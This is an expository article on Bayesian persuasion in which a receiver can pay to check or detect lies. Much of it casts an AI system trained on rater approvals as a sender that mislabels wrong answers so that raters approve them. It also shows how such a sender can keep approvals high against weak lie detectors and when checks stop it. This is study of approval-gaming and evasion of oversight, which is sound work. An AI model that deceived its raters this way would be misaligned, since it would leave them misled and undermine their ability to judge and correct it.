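# Persuading a receiver who must pay to check or to pay attention

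## The persuasion game and the price of checking

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how one party, the sender, can influence the decision of another, the receiver, by choosing what evidence she will see. The receiver knows what the sender wants and how it selects its evidence, and she draws the statistically correct conclusion from what she sees. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that the sender can often still gain, and most later work on the subject starts from their model.

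In the basic persuasion game, the receiver sees only what the sender shows her. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) notes that analyses of the game typically leave out fact-checking, though real receivers may well do some. A politician can commission her own research on a drug, and a buyer can look up a product before paying for it, if they are willing to spend the time or money. How much the sender can still gain depends on what checking costs and what the receiver learns from it.

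A person who rates an AI system's answers is a receiver in this sense. She approves or rejects each answer based on the answer itself and the explanation that comes with it, often without knowing whether it is correct. She could run the code or look up the reference, but that takes time. If developers train the system on her approvals, training favours whatever earns approval, correct or not, and that is enough to make the system a sender. The theory fits this case imperfectly, because the receiver in the theory knows the sender's policy exactly, while a rater has at best an impression of it from past answers.

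### Thirty percent correct, sixty percent approved

Suppose that 30% of the system's answers are correct. The state, which the receiver wants to know, is whether a given answer is correct. The prior is the probability that both parties initially assign to "correct", here 0.3. Before anyone learns the state, the sender picks an evidence policy, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. It must then follow the rule and pass on whatever message results. The receiver sees the policy and the message, updates her prior to a posterior by Bayes' rule, and approves or rejects the answer. She earns 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, so she approves if her posterior is at least 0.5 (the model breaks ties in the sender's favour). The sender earns 1 from every approval, whether or not the answer is correct.

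If the sender reveals nothing, the receiver rejects every answer, since each is more likely wrong than right. If it reveals which answers are correct, she approves only those, which are 30% of the total. The sender gets more approvals by labeling every correct answer "correct", giving the same label to three in seven of the incorrect ones, and labeling the rest "incorrect". (The labels stand for anything that can raise or lower her confidence, such as an explanation that looks sound or one with a visible gap.) Out of 100 answers, the 30 correct ones and 30 of the 70 incorrect ones are labeled "correct". An answer with that label has a 50% chance of being correct, which is just enough for the receiver to approve it. She therefore approves 60 of the 100 answers, half of which are wrong.

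The numbers come from Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor and a judge, in which the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent but convicts 60% of all defendants. The evidence doesn't make her right more often, just as the labels don't help someone judging answers. Rejecting every answer is right 70% of the time. Following the labels is right for the 30 correct answers and the 40 labeled "incorrect", which is also 70 out of 100.

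No policy can win the sender approval more than 60% of the time, because posteriors must average to the prior under every policy. A message's posterior times its probability is the probability that the message appears and the answer is correct. Summed over all messages, these products give the probability that the answer is correct, which is the prior. In the example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The receiver approves only when her posterior is at least 0.5, so 0.5 times the probability of approval cannot exceed 0.3, which limits that probability to 0.3/0.5. In general, with a prior p below the approval threshold t, the ceiling is p/t. If a wrong approval hurts the receiver four times as much as a wrong rejection, her threshold is 0.8 and the ceiling drops to 37.5%.

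Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that every set of posteriors that averages to the prior comes from some policy. The probability of a message in a given state is the posterior on that state times the overall probability of the message, divided by the prior on that state. The probability that an incorrect answer is labelled "correct" is therefore 0.5 × 0.6/0.7, or 3/7. This result lets the sender choose posteriors directly instead of messages.

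That lets us find the best policy with a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's posterior. In the example, the payoff is zero below 0.5 and one from there on. A policy with two messages corresponds to two points on the graph, and its average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between them. The most the sender can get at each prior is the height of the smallest concave curve that never falls below the payoff graph. Economists call this construction concavification. In the example, the curve rises in a straight line from zero at posterior 0 to one at posterior 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6, and the best policy uses the posteriors at the two ends of the sloping line, 0 and 0.5. The method works for other payoffs too. Where the payoff graph is already concave, the sender does best to show nothing, and where it is convex, to show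 everything.

All of this assumes commitment, meaning that the sender is bound to its rule. If the sender could choose the label after seeing the answer, it would always write "correct", so the label would carry no information and the receiver would reject everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with cases such as prosecutors, who must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused, and drug trials, whose designs researchers must register in advance. They also prove that no other communication game between the same two parties gives the sender a larger gain, so 60% remains an upper bound without commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes one way to reach that bound without commitment, in which the sender runs an experiment several times and discloses a single outcome. A trained AI system comes close to commitment in one respect, because its weights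 stay the same between answers until someone retrains it.

### Three things a receiver might buy

At a posterior of 0.5, the receiver will be wrong half the time whatever she does, and learning the truth is never worth more to her than at this posterior. The sender's best policy against a receiver who cannot check therefore brings her to the point where she would most like to check. Kamenica and Gentzkow recognized that a judge who has just received the incriminating signal would gain from even a small amount of further information. Their method still works when the receiver can check. One redraws the plot to show the sender's expected payoff after the receiver has done her own research, then takes the concave curve over that. The new plot's shape depends on what information she can buy.

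The receiver might buy independent evidence about the state, as when a rater runs the code herself. Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, let the receiver acquire such evidence in any form and amount. In Yang (2024), *Information Design with Costly State Verification*, a check reveals the state only with some probability, while in Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, it always does. As Lukyanov and Safaryan stress, independent evidence can overturn an approval, but it can also help the sender by leading the receiver to approve a good case she was about to reject. It cannot help in this way under the 60% policy, because no correct answer is ever labeled "incorrect". A sender that discloses less, say because evidence is expensive to produce, may rely on the receiver's checks to get good cases approved.

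Paying attention differs from checking independent evidence because the receiver takes in only what the sender has already put in front of her, for instance by reading a long explanation to the end. UCLA's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* gives the example of an online retailer whose customers don't absorb everything on the page and choose how long, and in what order, to scan it. *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Bloedel 2021, presenting joint work with Ilya Segal) models a receiver who must spend effort to process the sender's own signals. However carefully she reads, she cannot learn more than the message contains, so the sender's policy limits her knowledge in a way that independent evidence would not. The sender in such a model has to manage both what she reads and what she concludes from it.

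Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, give the receiver a device that tests the message and catches a lie with some probability. They vary the device's accuracy, not a fee for using it. Suppose it catches a quarter of the false "correct" labels and never flags a true one. Of the 30 false labels in the example, 22.5 now go undetected on average, so the posterior after an unflagged "correct" is 30/52.5, or 0.57, which is more than the receiver needs to approve. The sender can therefore label more wrong answers "correct" and still win approval, and Min and Ederer find that under full commitment it does lie more as detection improves. A check that exposes every wrong answer, whatever its label, doesn't have this effect, because extra false labels then win no approvals.

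### What a check costs

In the simplest case, the receiver pays a fixed fee for a check that reveals the state with certainty. With a payoff of 1 for a right decision, a check is worth her current chance of being wrong. That is 0.5 at a posterior of 0.5, 0.1 at a posterior of 0.9 or 0.1, and nothing at 0 or 1. She checks when the fee is lower than this value. Under the 60% policy, she would check every answer labelled "correct" at a fee of 0.4 and none at a fee of 0.6. Lukyanov and Safaryan use this form but let each receiver draw a private fee from a range, so the probability of a check rises smoothly with the value of checking.

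The other standard form lets the receiver buy as much or as little information as she likes and charges for the uncertainty it removes. It comes from the theory of rational inattention, which Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, introduced by supposing that actions can depend on observations only through a channel of limited capacity. People in this theory cannot take in everything, but they choose well what to take in. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, which at a posterior μ equals

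−μ ln μ − (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ).

Entropy peaks at 0.69 when μ is 0.5 and is zero when μ is 0 or 1. The cost of a check is a price λ times the expected fall in entropy, which is entropy before the check minus average entropy after it. Sims set a hard limit on this fall. In much of the later work, the receiver pays for it instead.

With a fixed fee, the receiver learns either the whole truth or nothing. When she instead pays λ per unit of information, moving from a posterior of 0.5 to certainty costs 0.69λ, while a check that leaves her 90% sure, one way or the other, costs 0.37λ. The cost of extra accuracy rises so steeply near certainty that she never becomes fully certain. At a posterior of exactly 0.5, she always buys some information, however high λ is, because the first small amount costs almost nothing and already improves her decision.

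Which form is more realistic depends on the task. In the review *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) defend entropy as a benchmark because it is tractable and because, when information is optimally coded, the expected fall in entropy is proportional to the number of symbols a person has to receive. They also list cases where it fits badly. People find it much harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than 10 from 90, although entropy can assign both tasks the same cost. A prospector has to drill a well to find out whether there is oil underground, and a plain observation cost describes that better. It also better describes a rater who runs a test suite. A rater who skims a long proof, and could always read it a little more closely, is nearer to the entropy model, though the proof isn't optimally coded for her.

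Many theorems do not require a cost based on entropy. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, define a wider class of costs, called uniformly posterior-separable, which can replace entropy with another strictly concave function of the posterior and keep the rest of the formula. "Uniformly" means that the function stays the same whatever belief the receiver starts from. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2*, contrasts this condition with the looser class in which the function may change. Under a uniformly posterior-separable cost, research done in two steps costs the same on average as research done in one. Matysková and Montes use this property to show that, in their model, a sender with free evidence can supply whatever the receiver would have found out for herself without giving her a reason to investigate further, so there is always an equilibrium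 in which she never checks. They also construct a counterexample with a fixed fee for a signal of limited accuracy, where the argument fails, so the form of the cost is a substantive assumption about what checking is like.

Models also differ in who pays for information, so a result about "cheaper information" can refer to the sender's cost or the receiver's. In *Costly Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) attach an entropy cost to the sender's evidence, and the receiver has nothing to buy. At a price of 2 per unit of entropy, the prosecutor in the original example no longer proves anybody innocent, because proof is too expensive. The judge's posteriors are 0.15 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 0.5, and convictions fall from 60% to 43%. At a price of 10, the prosecutor does not investigate at all. The judge is equally well off in every case, since she never receives evidence strong enough to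 make her strictly prefer a conviction. In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, the receiver pays a fee to check, and the sender pays a cost that grows with the variance of the posteriors it induces.

### Four measures of distortion

Entropy ranks all evidence policies on a single scale. The statistician David Blackwell proposed a stricter comparison, under which one policy is more informative than another only if every decision-maker, whatever her stakes, would do at least as well with it. With two states and two messages, a policy is more informative than another if its posteriors lie further apart on both sides. Full disclosure, with posteriors 0 and 1, ranks above the 60% policy, with 0 and 0.5, which ranks above the prosecutor's, with 0.15 and 0.5. Many pairs can't be ranked. For example, a receiver with an approval threshold of 0.8 would prefer posteriors of 0.15 and 0.9 to posteriors of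 0 and 0.5, while a receiver with a threshold of 0.1 would have the opposite preference.

So a policy can rank as more informative without helping a particular receiver. The 60% policy removes about a third of the rater's initial uncertainty, as measured by entropy, but she decides no better than before.

So "distortion" can refer to several quantities. One is the sender's gain, the probability of approval beyond what a fully informed receiver would grant. (Kamenica and Gentzkow measure the gain relative to the payoff with no evidence, which gives 60 points in the example instead of 30.) Another is the rate of false messages, the share of wrong answers labeled "correct". A third is what the receiver knows after both the message and her own check, and a fourth is her welfare after subtracting the cost of checking. The table gives all four for the example, using the share of right decisions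 as a rough stand-in for final knowledge.

| Evidence and checking | Approvals | Sender's gain | Wrong answers labelled "correct" | Right decisions | Receiver's payoff net of fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence, no check | 0% | −30 points | none | 70% | 0.70 |
| Full disclosure, no check | 30% | 0 | none | 100% | 1.00 |
| 60% policy, no check | 60% | +30 points | 43% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 60% policy, every "correct" label checked at a fee of 0.4 | 30% | 0 | 43% | 100% | 0.76 |

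In the last row, the checks eliminate the sender's gain and make every decision correct, but the labels are as false as before. The receiver is barely better off, because the fees take up four fifths of what the checks are worth to her. Neither her decisions nor the labels alone would show the full effect of the checks.

The last row also assumes that the sender keeps its policy fixed, but a sender that expected the checks would change it. The sender could make the label "correct" more reliable, which means using it less often. This could raise the receiver's posterior enough that checking is no longer worth paying a fee of 0.4, and the sender would recover some of the lost approvals.

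## How the threat of a check limits the sender

At a fee of 0.4, the receiver approves an answer without checking only if her posterior that it is correct is at least 0.6. The sender can still label all 30 correct answers "correct", but it can give that label to only 20 wrong ones. The receiver then approves 50 of the 100 answers and gets 80 right, and she pays no fees because she never checks. If she had no way to check, the sender could label 30 wrong answers "correct", and she would approve 60 answers and get 70 right.

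The option to check has taken away a third of the sender's gain, even though the receiver does not use it. This is the best argument for checking as a way to limit the sender, because the receiver doesn't have to spend anything or promise anything in advance. The sender knows that the receiver would check if the label became less reliable, because checking would then be in her own interest.

### The ceiling with a perfect check

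The same reasoning works for any fee c up to 0.5. A check is worth the receiver's chance of being wrong without it, so she approves without checking when her posterior μ is at least 1 − c (ties again go to the sender), rejects without checking when μ is below c, and checks in between. If the fee is above 0.5, she never checks, and the game is the same as the basic one.

The sender could let her check, but it would lose by it. She approves a checked answer only if it is correct, so each correct answer in a checked group brings the sender one approval. In a group that she approves unchecked at a posterior of 1 − c, each correct answer brings 1/(1 − c) approvals, because some wrong answers get through with it. The best policy puts every correct answer in the unchecked group, adds as many wrong ones as the group can bear, and labels the remaining wrong answers "incorrect". Correct answers make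 up a share p of all answers and a share 1 − c of the group. The size of the group, which is the most approval the sender can get, is therefore

p/(1 − c).

A fully informed receiver would approve p, so the sender's gain is

p/(1 − c) − p = pc/(1 − c).

When the fee is small, the sender's gain is roughly p times c, so halving the fee roughly halves the gain. At a fee of 0.05 and a prior of 0.3, the sender labels about one in 44 wrong answers "correct".

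Unlike in the basic game, the receiver now benefits from the sender's evidence. If the fee is 0.25, then without the sender's labels she would check every answer and keep 0.75 after paying. With the labels, she is right 90% of the time and pays nothing. After the label "correct", she is exactly as well off as if she had checked, so her gain comes from the label "incorrect", which covers 60% of answers, is always true, and saves her the fee.

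The formula applies to any prior below 1 − c, including priors at which a receiver who cannot check would approve without evidence. Suppose 60% of the system's answers are correct. A rater who cannot check approves all of them. If she can check for a fee of 0.3, she requires a posterior of 0.7, so the sender has to label some wrong answers "incorrect". Approvals fall from 100% to 86%, or to 67% if the fee is 0.1.

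The sender's limit depends on the fee relative to the harm from a wrong approval. If a wrong approval hurts the receiver four times as much as a wrong rejection, the ceiling without checks is 37.5%, and approving unchecked carries an expected loss of 4(1 − μ). At a fee of 0.4, she therefore approves without checking only if the posterior is at least 0.9, and the ceiling drops to 33.3%. With equal stakes, the ceiling at the same fee was 50%.

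### When she can check as much or as little as she likes

A perfect check is a special case because it leaves nothing more to find out. Matysková and Montes (working paper 2021; *Journal of Economic Theory*, 2023) instead let the receiver choose how much evidence to gather, at a uniformly posterior-separable cost such as the entropy cost. Their main result is that the sender always has an optimal policy that gives the receiver no reason to gather any.

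To illustrate the proof with numbers, let the price of information λ be 1 and suppose the sender keeps to the 60% policy. When the receiver sees the label "correct", her posterior is 0.5. She then gathers evidence that moves it to 0.73 or 0.27 with equal probability, and she approves only at 0.73. The sender's approvals fall from 60% to 30%.

But the sender could have done this research itself at no cost, by splitting the message "correct" into two messages with posteriors of 0.73 and 0.27. The receiver would not then look further, because research in two steps costs her at least as much as research in one. If going beyond 0.73 were worth the cost, she would already have done so. She makes the same decisions as before, so the sender gets the same approvals, but she saves the cost of the research. The sender can convert any policy that leads to checks in this way, so it loses nothing by considering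 only policies that don't.

That turns the problem into ordinary persuasion with one extra condition, and the sender can usually improve while still meeting that condition. In the example, the message at 0.27 is wasteful because the receiver rejects every answer in it, even though 27% are correct. The sender does better to move these correct answers into the message at 0.73, along with as many wrong ones as possible while keeping 73% of that message's answers correct. The receiver then approves 41% of all answers.

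The value of 0.73 comes from weighing accuracy against its price. Suppose she starts at 0.5 and buys evidence that takes her to μ or to 1 − μ, so that she is right with probability μ. A small increase in μ raises her payoff by the same amount. It also lowers entropy, at a rate of ln(μ/(1 − μ)), and each unit costs her λ. She stops where λ ln(μ/(1 − μ)) = 1, which gives

μ = 1/(1 + e^(−1/λ)).

At this posterior or above, she approves without any research. The most the sender can get is the prior divided by this number, p(1 + e^(−1/λ)), and its gain is

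p·e^(−1/λ).

The table applies both formulas to a prior of 0.3. These figures do not appear in Matysková and Montes or in Yang; they are calculated from the papers' conditions for not checking. Matysková and Montes derive the entropy threshold for a buyer who gains 1 from a good purchase and loses 1 from a bad one. The rater has the same amount at stake between approving and rejecting, so her threshold is the same.

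| Cost of checking | Posterior needed | Approvals | Sender's gain | Wrong answers labelled "correct" | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee c = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.316 | 1.6 points | 2% | 98% |
| Fee c = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.333 | 3.3 points | 5% | 97% |
| Fee c = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 10 points | 14% | 90% |
| Fee c = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 30 points | 43% | 70% |
| Entropy price λ = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.341 | 4.1 points | 6% | 96% |
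| Entropy price λ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.410 | 11.0 points | 16% | 89% |
| Entropy price λ = 2 | 0.62 | 0.482 | 18.2 points | 26% | 82% |

The receiver checks nothing in any row, so the last column is also her payoff.

The two kinds of cost are hard to compare directly, but one can match them by how much the receiver must pay to learn the truth for certain. Starting from a posterior of 0.5, this costs 0.5 with either a fee of 0.5 or an entropy price of 0.72. With the fee, the sender still gets its full 60%. With the entropy price, it needs a posterior of 0.8 and gets only 37.5%, because the receiver can buy a little evidence for very little money. She is therefore a threat to the sender even when she would never pay for the whole truth. Similarly, letting a rater spot-check one step of a proof with little effort may limit the sender more than reducing the effort of checking the whole proof.

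Matysková and Montes also give the condition for other stakes and for more than two states or actions. With an entropy cost, the receiver takes action a without research if, for every other action a′,

Σ μ(ω) e^([u(a′, ω) − u(a, ω)]/λ) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over the states ω and u is her payoff. When a wrong approval hurts four times as much as a wrong rejection and λ is 1, she needs a posterior of 0.988, which limits the sender to 30.4%. The condition is linear in her beliefs, so the set of beliefs at which she takes a given action without research has a finite number of corners. The sender needs to consider only policies whose posteriors lie at such corners, which in the rater's case with equal stakes and λ = 1 are 0, 0.27, 0.73 and 1.

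Matysková and Montes prove that the sender always has a best policy in their model, which has one receiver. Montes (2025), in *Existence of equilibria in persuasion games with costly information acquisition*, shows that with several receivers, a best policy is guaranteed to exist if the cost function meets a stronger version of the uniformly posterior-separable condition. Montes also gives an example in which the cost function does not meet the stronger version and the sender has no best policy, even if the receivers break all ties in its favor.

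### Who gains when checking gets cheaper

In Matysková and Montes's model, the sender never gains from a lower checking cost, however many states and actions there are. If the receiver doesn't check after a message when the cost is low, she won't check after it when the cost is higher, because not checking is still free and every check costs more than before. Every policy that avoids checking at the low cost therefore also avoids it at the higher cost, and some other policies may too. Lowering the cost can therefore only reduce the number of policies the sender can use without being checked.

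Matysková and Montes prove that a lower cost of checking never hurts the receiver if there are two states and two actions and the sender benefits from persuasion at every cost. (They also rule out certain ties in the sender's preferences, which could leave it with several best policies.) Their proof considers the possible conflicts of interest case by case. If both parties want the same action in each state, the sender reveals everything at any cost of checking. If they want opposite actions in each state, any evidence that helps the receiver hurts the sender. The sender then reveals nothing when the cost is low enough, so this case fails the condition that the sender benefits at every cost.

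The remaining case is a sender who wants approval in both states, as in the rater's case. The sender's best policy leaves the receiver with one of two posteriors, either 0 or the lowest at which she approves without checking. When the cost of checking falls, the second posterior rises and the first stays at 0, so the policy becomes more informative in Blackwell's sense. She doesn't pay for checks before or after the change, so the better evidence cannot make her worse off.

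The theorem can fail when the receiver has more than two actions. Matysková and Montes give an example with five in which a lower cost of checking leaves her worse off. The theorem does hold for a rater who can only approve or reject, and for her it is a very favourable result. It also means that the number of checks she runs is a poor measure of how much the ability to check helps her. Even if she never runs the test suite, the sender would return to the 60% policy if it were removed.

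### Checks that do take place

People do check in practice, so some assumption behind the no-checking result must fail. It may be the assumption that the receiver can buy any amount of evidence. Suppose she can buy only one test, which costs 0.05 and gives the right verdict 80% of the time whether the answer is correct or not. Matysková and Montes's formulas for such a test imply that she runs it when her posterior is between 0.25 and 0.75. A sender that wants to avoid the test must therefore raise her posterior to 0.75, and it gets approval 40% of the time.

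The sender can do slightly better by inviting the receiver to run the test. It gives a tenth of the answers a message that puts her posterior at 0.75, and she approves these unchecked. It gives the other nine tenths a message that puts her posterior at 0.25, where she is just willing to run the test. The test passes 35% of this second group, including some answers it should fail, and she approves those that pass. In total, she approves 41.5% of all answers.

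The sender cannot get the same result by running the test itself and announcing the verdict. After a favourable verdict the receiver's posterior would be 0.57, and it would still be well worth paying 0.05 to run her own test, which would overturn some of the approvals. A receiver with a flexible technology stops when further evidence is no longer worth its price, whereas one with a single fixed test stops because she has nothing left to buy. If the sender runs the test for her, she can still buy her own.

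Once the sender relies on the test, it can also gain from a lower fee. In this example, the sender's approvals rise from 41.5% to 43.3% as the fee falls from 0.05 to zero, because the receiver becomes willing to test answers with an even lower posterior. Matysková and Montes find the same reversal in their version of the example. Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier (2020) showed that a rigid test can hurt the receiver as well.

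The result can also fail with flexible evidence, if research takes less effort the more she already knows. A rater who has heard that the error is probably in one particular function may find it in a minute. The sender's evidence, meant to make research unnecessary, can then lead her to do research she would not otherwise have done. Matysková and Montes build such an example, with three actions, in which the sender's only optimal policy leads to checks.

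Checks can also happen because the sender may not know what they cost. In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, this is possible even if the sender's evidence is free, because a single public message has to serve receivers with different fees. Suppose the fees are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Some receivers will then check at any posterior below 1. With a posterior of 0.5 after "correct", everyone checks and the sender gets 30% approval. With a posterior of 0.9, a fifth of them check and it gets 33%. Their formula for approvals puts the best posterior at 0.71, where 59% of receivers check the label and the sender gets 35%. If every receiver had a known fee of 0.25, the average, the sender would get 40%. So the sender can do worse when it doesn't know the fee, even though receivers do pay for checks in that case.

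### A check that sometimes fails

Yang works out the sender's best policy when a check may fail and quality is a matter of degree. (A 2026 version of the paper, with a new title, is in the *Journal of Economic Theory*.) The sender wants a project accepted. The receiver's payoff from accepting is the project's quality minus its cost, and she gets zero from rejecting. She can pay a fee to try to learn the exact quality. The attempt succeeds with the same probability at every quality, so she learns nothing when it fails.

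In Yang's numerical example, an online platform earns a commission on each sale. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the price is 0.6, so a customer who knew the quality would buy 40% of the products. If customers cannot check, the platform recommends everything above a quality of 0.2. The average quality of the recommended products then equals the price, which is just enough for customers to buy them. The platform sells 80% of its products, and customers gain nothing on average.

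Now let a customer check for a fee of 0.01, with a success rate of 0.9. The platform's best policy has three messages:

| Quality | Message | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.34 | Not recommended | Does not buy |
| 0.34 to 0.50, and above 0.92 | Recommended, without details | Checks, then buys unless she finds quality below 0.6 |
| 0.50 to 0.92 | Buy immediately | Buys without checking |

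Yang proves that the sender never needs more than three messages. A message can lead the customer to check or not, and to buy or not if she learns nothing more, which makes four combinations. The platform doesn't need the one in which she checks and buys only on good news. If it revealed the quality of those products instead, the good ones would always sell, not just when the check succeeds, and it would lose no sales of the bad ones, because she wasn't buying them anyway.

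Oddly, the policy gives the very best products the same message as the worst of the recommended ones. This happens because the "buy immediately" group has to meet two conditions. Its average quality must be at least the price, and a check must not be worth its fee. A product of quality 0.95 helps much more with the first condition than one of 0.65, because it can make up for a worse product in the group. Both help equally with the second, since a check on either would only waste the fee. The platform therefore puts the moderately good products in the "buy immediately" group and keeps the best ones for the group that customers check, where their high quality makes up for the worst products.

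The reasoning reverses for products whose quality is below the price. The customer has little reason to check a product of quality 0.55, because she would lose only 0.05 by buying it, but she has a strong reason to check one of quality 0.35. The platform therefore mixes the products just below the price in with those she buys immediately, where they sell every time. It puts the worse ones in the group she checks, where they sell only when the check fails.

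The platform's payoff is the share of products it sells, which falls from 0.8 to 0.516. Products worth their price make up 40 percentage points of that 51.6%. Another 10 points are near misses that customers buy unchecked, and 1.6 are worse products that they buy after a failed check. The platform's gain over what informed customers would buy drops from 40 points to under 12. Yang gives the customer's payoff as 0.0755, up from 0, though calculating it from the example's rounded cutoffs gives about 0.070 after fees. Full information would be worth 0.08 to her.

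Much of this is due to her own ability to check. Without the platform, she could try to check every product and make 0.062. Under the platform's policy, she checks only 24% of them and makes somewhat more.

The threat of a check makes the platform's recommendations more honest only if the customer can decide when to check. Yang compares the model with one in which the customer learns the quality with a fixed probability, whatever message she gets. These automatic checks still stop bad purchases, but the platform keeps its original cutoff of 0.2, so its recommendations are no more honest. The message matters only to customers who don't learn the quality, so the platform designs it for them, just as it would if nobody could check.

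If the check always succeeds, the platform's best policy never leads the customer to check. The platform gains nothing from having a bad product checked, because the customer then won't buy it. So it returns to a single cutoff, high enough that checking isn't worth the fee. The same happens if the check can fail but the customer can repeat it as often as she likes. After a failed attempt she knows no more than before, so if the first attempt was worth the fee, the next one is too, and she continues until she knows the quality. In the example, Yang's formulas then give a cutoff of 0.494, and sales fall slightly further, to 50.6%.

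Yang's conclusion about the sender agrees with Matysková and Montes's. Although customers do check, the platform is better off when the fee is higher and worse off when checks succeed more often. The effect on the customer is harder to establish, because the policy has several cutoffs that can move in different directions. Yang proves that a higher fee leaves the customer worse off when checks always succeed. Lukyanov and Safaryan report from the 2026 version that, when qualities are spread evenly as in the example, a lower fee or more reliable checks never make the customer's final decision less likely to be right. This result does not account for what the customer spends on checking.

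## How a sender can cancel out better lie detection

A lie detector shows the receiver only whether the sender's label is false, whereas the checks described so far give her information about the answer itself. The sender can therefore respond to a better detector by changing how often he lies. Min and Ederer show that below a critical level of accuracy, improving the detector changes neither side's payoff, because a committed sender lies more and fully cancels out the improvement. They first circulated this result in 2021 and last revised the paper in December 2025.

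### Why a weak detector changes nothing

Suppose 100 out of 300 answers are correct, so the prior is one third. The receiver still approves if her posterior is at least 0.5, but she can no longer check an answer herself. Instead she has a detector that flags a false label with probability q and never flags a true one. The detector is free to use, and the sender knows q when choosing its policy.

With no detector, the sender labels all 100 correct answers "correct", along with 100 of the 200 wrong ones. The receiver approves these 200 answers and rejects the rest. Now suppose a detector catches each false "correct" with probability q = 0.25. If the sender kept the same labels, an unflagged "correct" would be more believable than it needs to be for the receiver to approve it. The sender therefore labels 133 wrong answers "correct", and the detector catches 33 of them. The other 100 go unflagged,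 so the receiver's posterior after an unflagged "correct" is back at 0.5.

When q is 0.5, the sender labels all 200 wrong answers "correct", and 100 again get through. The rate of lying about wrong answers rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 1 across the three detection rates, while the share of wrong answers that the receiver approves stays at 1/2. At each rate, she approves 200 answers and makes the right decision on 200 of the 300, which is no better than rejecting everything. Anyone who judged the detector by how many lies it flags would think it was working well, because that number rises from 0 to 33 to 100.

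A sender can cancel out better lie detection because it holds back some lies even when nobody can detect them. Without a detector, it labels half of its wrong answers "incorrect" so that the label "correct" stays believable. A detector also removes wrong answers from the group the receiver approves, and for each one it removes, the sender can label one more wrong answer "correct". At a detection rate of 0.5, the detector removes as many wrong answers as the sender held back before. The sender then labels everything "correct", so the label means nothing, and the receiver gets all her information from the detector's flags.

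That is also how to find the critical rate. It is the rate at which the detector alone could persuade her to approve unflagged answers, even though the sender labels everything "correct". With a prior p below the approval threshold t, it equals

1 − p(1 − t)/(t(1 − p)).

For the prior of 0.3 used earlier, the critical rate is 0.57. If wrong approvals hurt the receiver four times as much as wrong rejections, so that her threshold is 0.8, a prior of one third gives a critical rate of 0.875. Even a detector that catches six out of seven lies then doesn't help her. The detector has to be better to help her when she has more reason to doubt the answers or when a wrong approval would hurt her more.

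Min and Ederer assume that getting caught doesn't in itself bother the sender. The receiver rejects a wrong answer whether its label is honest or flagged, so the sender loses nothing by trying a lie. As Min and Ederer acknowledge, a dislike of lying would work largely against their result, and so would a fine.

### What happens above the critical rate

Suppose the detector now catches 75% of false labels. If the sender kept labelling everything "correct", the detector would catch 150 of the 200 wrong answers. The receiver would approve the other 150 answers, two thirds of which are correct. Her posterior would be higher than the sender needs, but the sender would have no wrong answers left to add to the group.

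The sender does better by labelling 53 of the 100 correct answers "incorrect", and loses no approvals by doing so. The detector flags 40 of these labels, so the receiver knows those answers are correct and approves them. The other 13 go unflagged. The sender also now truthfully labels 13 wrong answers "incorrect", and the detector cannot flag a true label. The receiver therefore sees 26 unflagged "incorrect" labels, half of them on correct answers. Her posterior for each is 0.5, and she approves all 26.

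The remaining 187 wrong answers are labelled "correct". The detector catches 140 of them, and the other 47 get through along with 47 correct answers. In total, the receiver approves 160 answers, ten more than if the sender had labelled everything "correct". The table shows the results of Min and Ederer's formulas for the example at each detection rate.

| Detection rate | Wrong answers labelled "correct" (of 200) | Correct answers labelled "incorrect" (of 100) | Approvals (of 300) | Right decisions (of 300) |
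|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 133 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 187 | 53 | 160 | 240 |
| 0.9 | 192 | 81 | 127 | 273 |
| 1 | any | any | 100 | 300 |

The receiver gains above the critical rate because the detector catches more wrong answers than the sender would have given up anyway. The false "incorrect" labels recover only part of the sender's loss.

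Min and Ederer prove that as detection improves, the sender's policy becomes less informative in Blackwell's sense up to the critical rate and more informative beyond it. Beyond that rate, the share of false labels is a poor guide to what the receiver learns. Nearly every label becomes false as the detection rate approaches 1, but the receiver knows the policy, so she can take a label that is almost always false to mean the opposite. At a detection rate of 0.75, four out of five answers labelled "incorrect" are correct.

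She would pay for a detector only if its detection rate exceeded the critical rate. In this example, with a payoff of 1 for each right decision, a detection rate of 0.5 is worth nothing to her, 0.75 is worth 0.13 per answer, and perfect detection is worth 0.33. Above the critical rate, each further point of accuracy is worth more than the last, so at a constant price per point she should buy either perfect detection or none. By contrast, when she could buy evidence about the answer itself at an entropy cost, even a small purchase was worthwhile.

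### Other messages, states and detectors

The sender does even better if it can be vague. Suppose it can also say that an answer is "correct or incorrect", which is always true. It can say this about the 100 correct answers and 100 of the wrong ones, and label the rest "incorrect". The receiver approves after the vague statement, just as she did after "correct" when there was no detector. Every statement the sender makes is true, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag any of them.

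A detector can also become useless when there are more than two states. Say there are nine products, three each of quality 0, 0.5 and 1, and the receiver approves a product if she expects its quality to be at least 0.8. The sender describes the three best products and two of the middling ones as "quality 0", and the other four as "quality 1". The first group's average quality is exactly 0.8, so she approves all five, the most the sender could get without a detector. Every description is false, so she learns nothing from a flag. Min and Ederer prove that with three or more states, and a receiver who can only approve or reject, the payoffs are the same at every detection rate.

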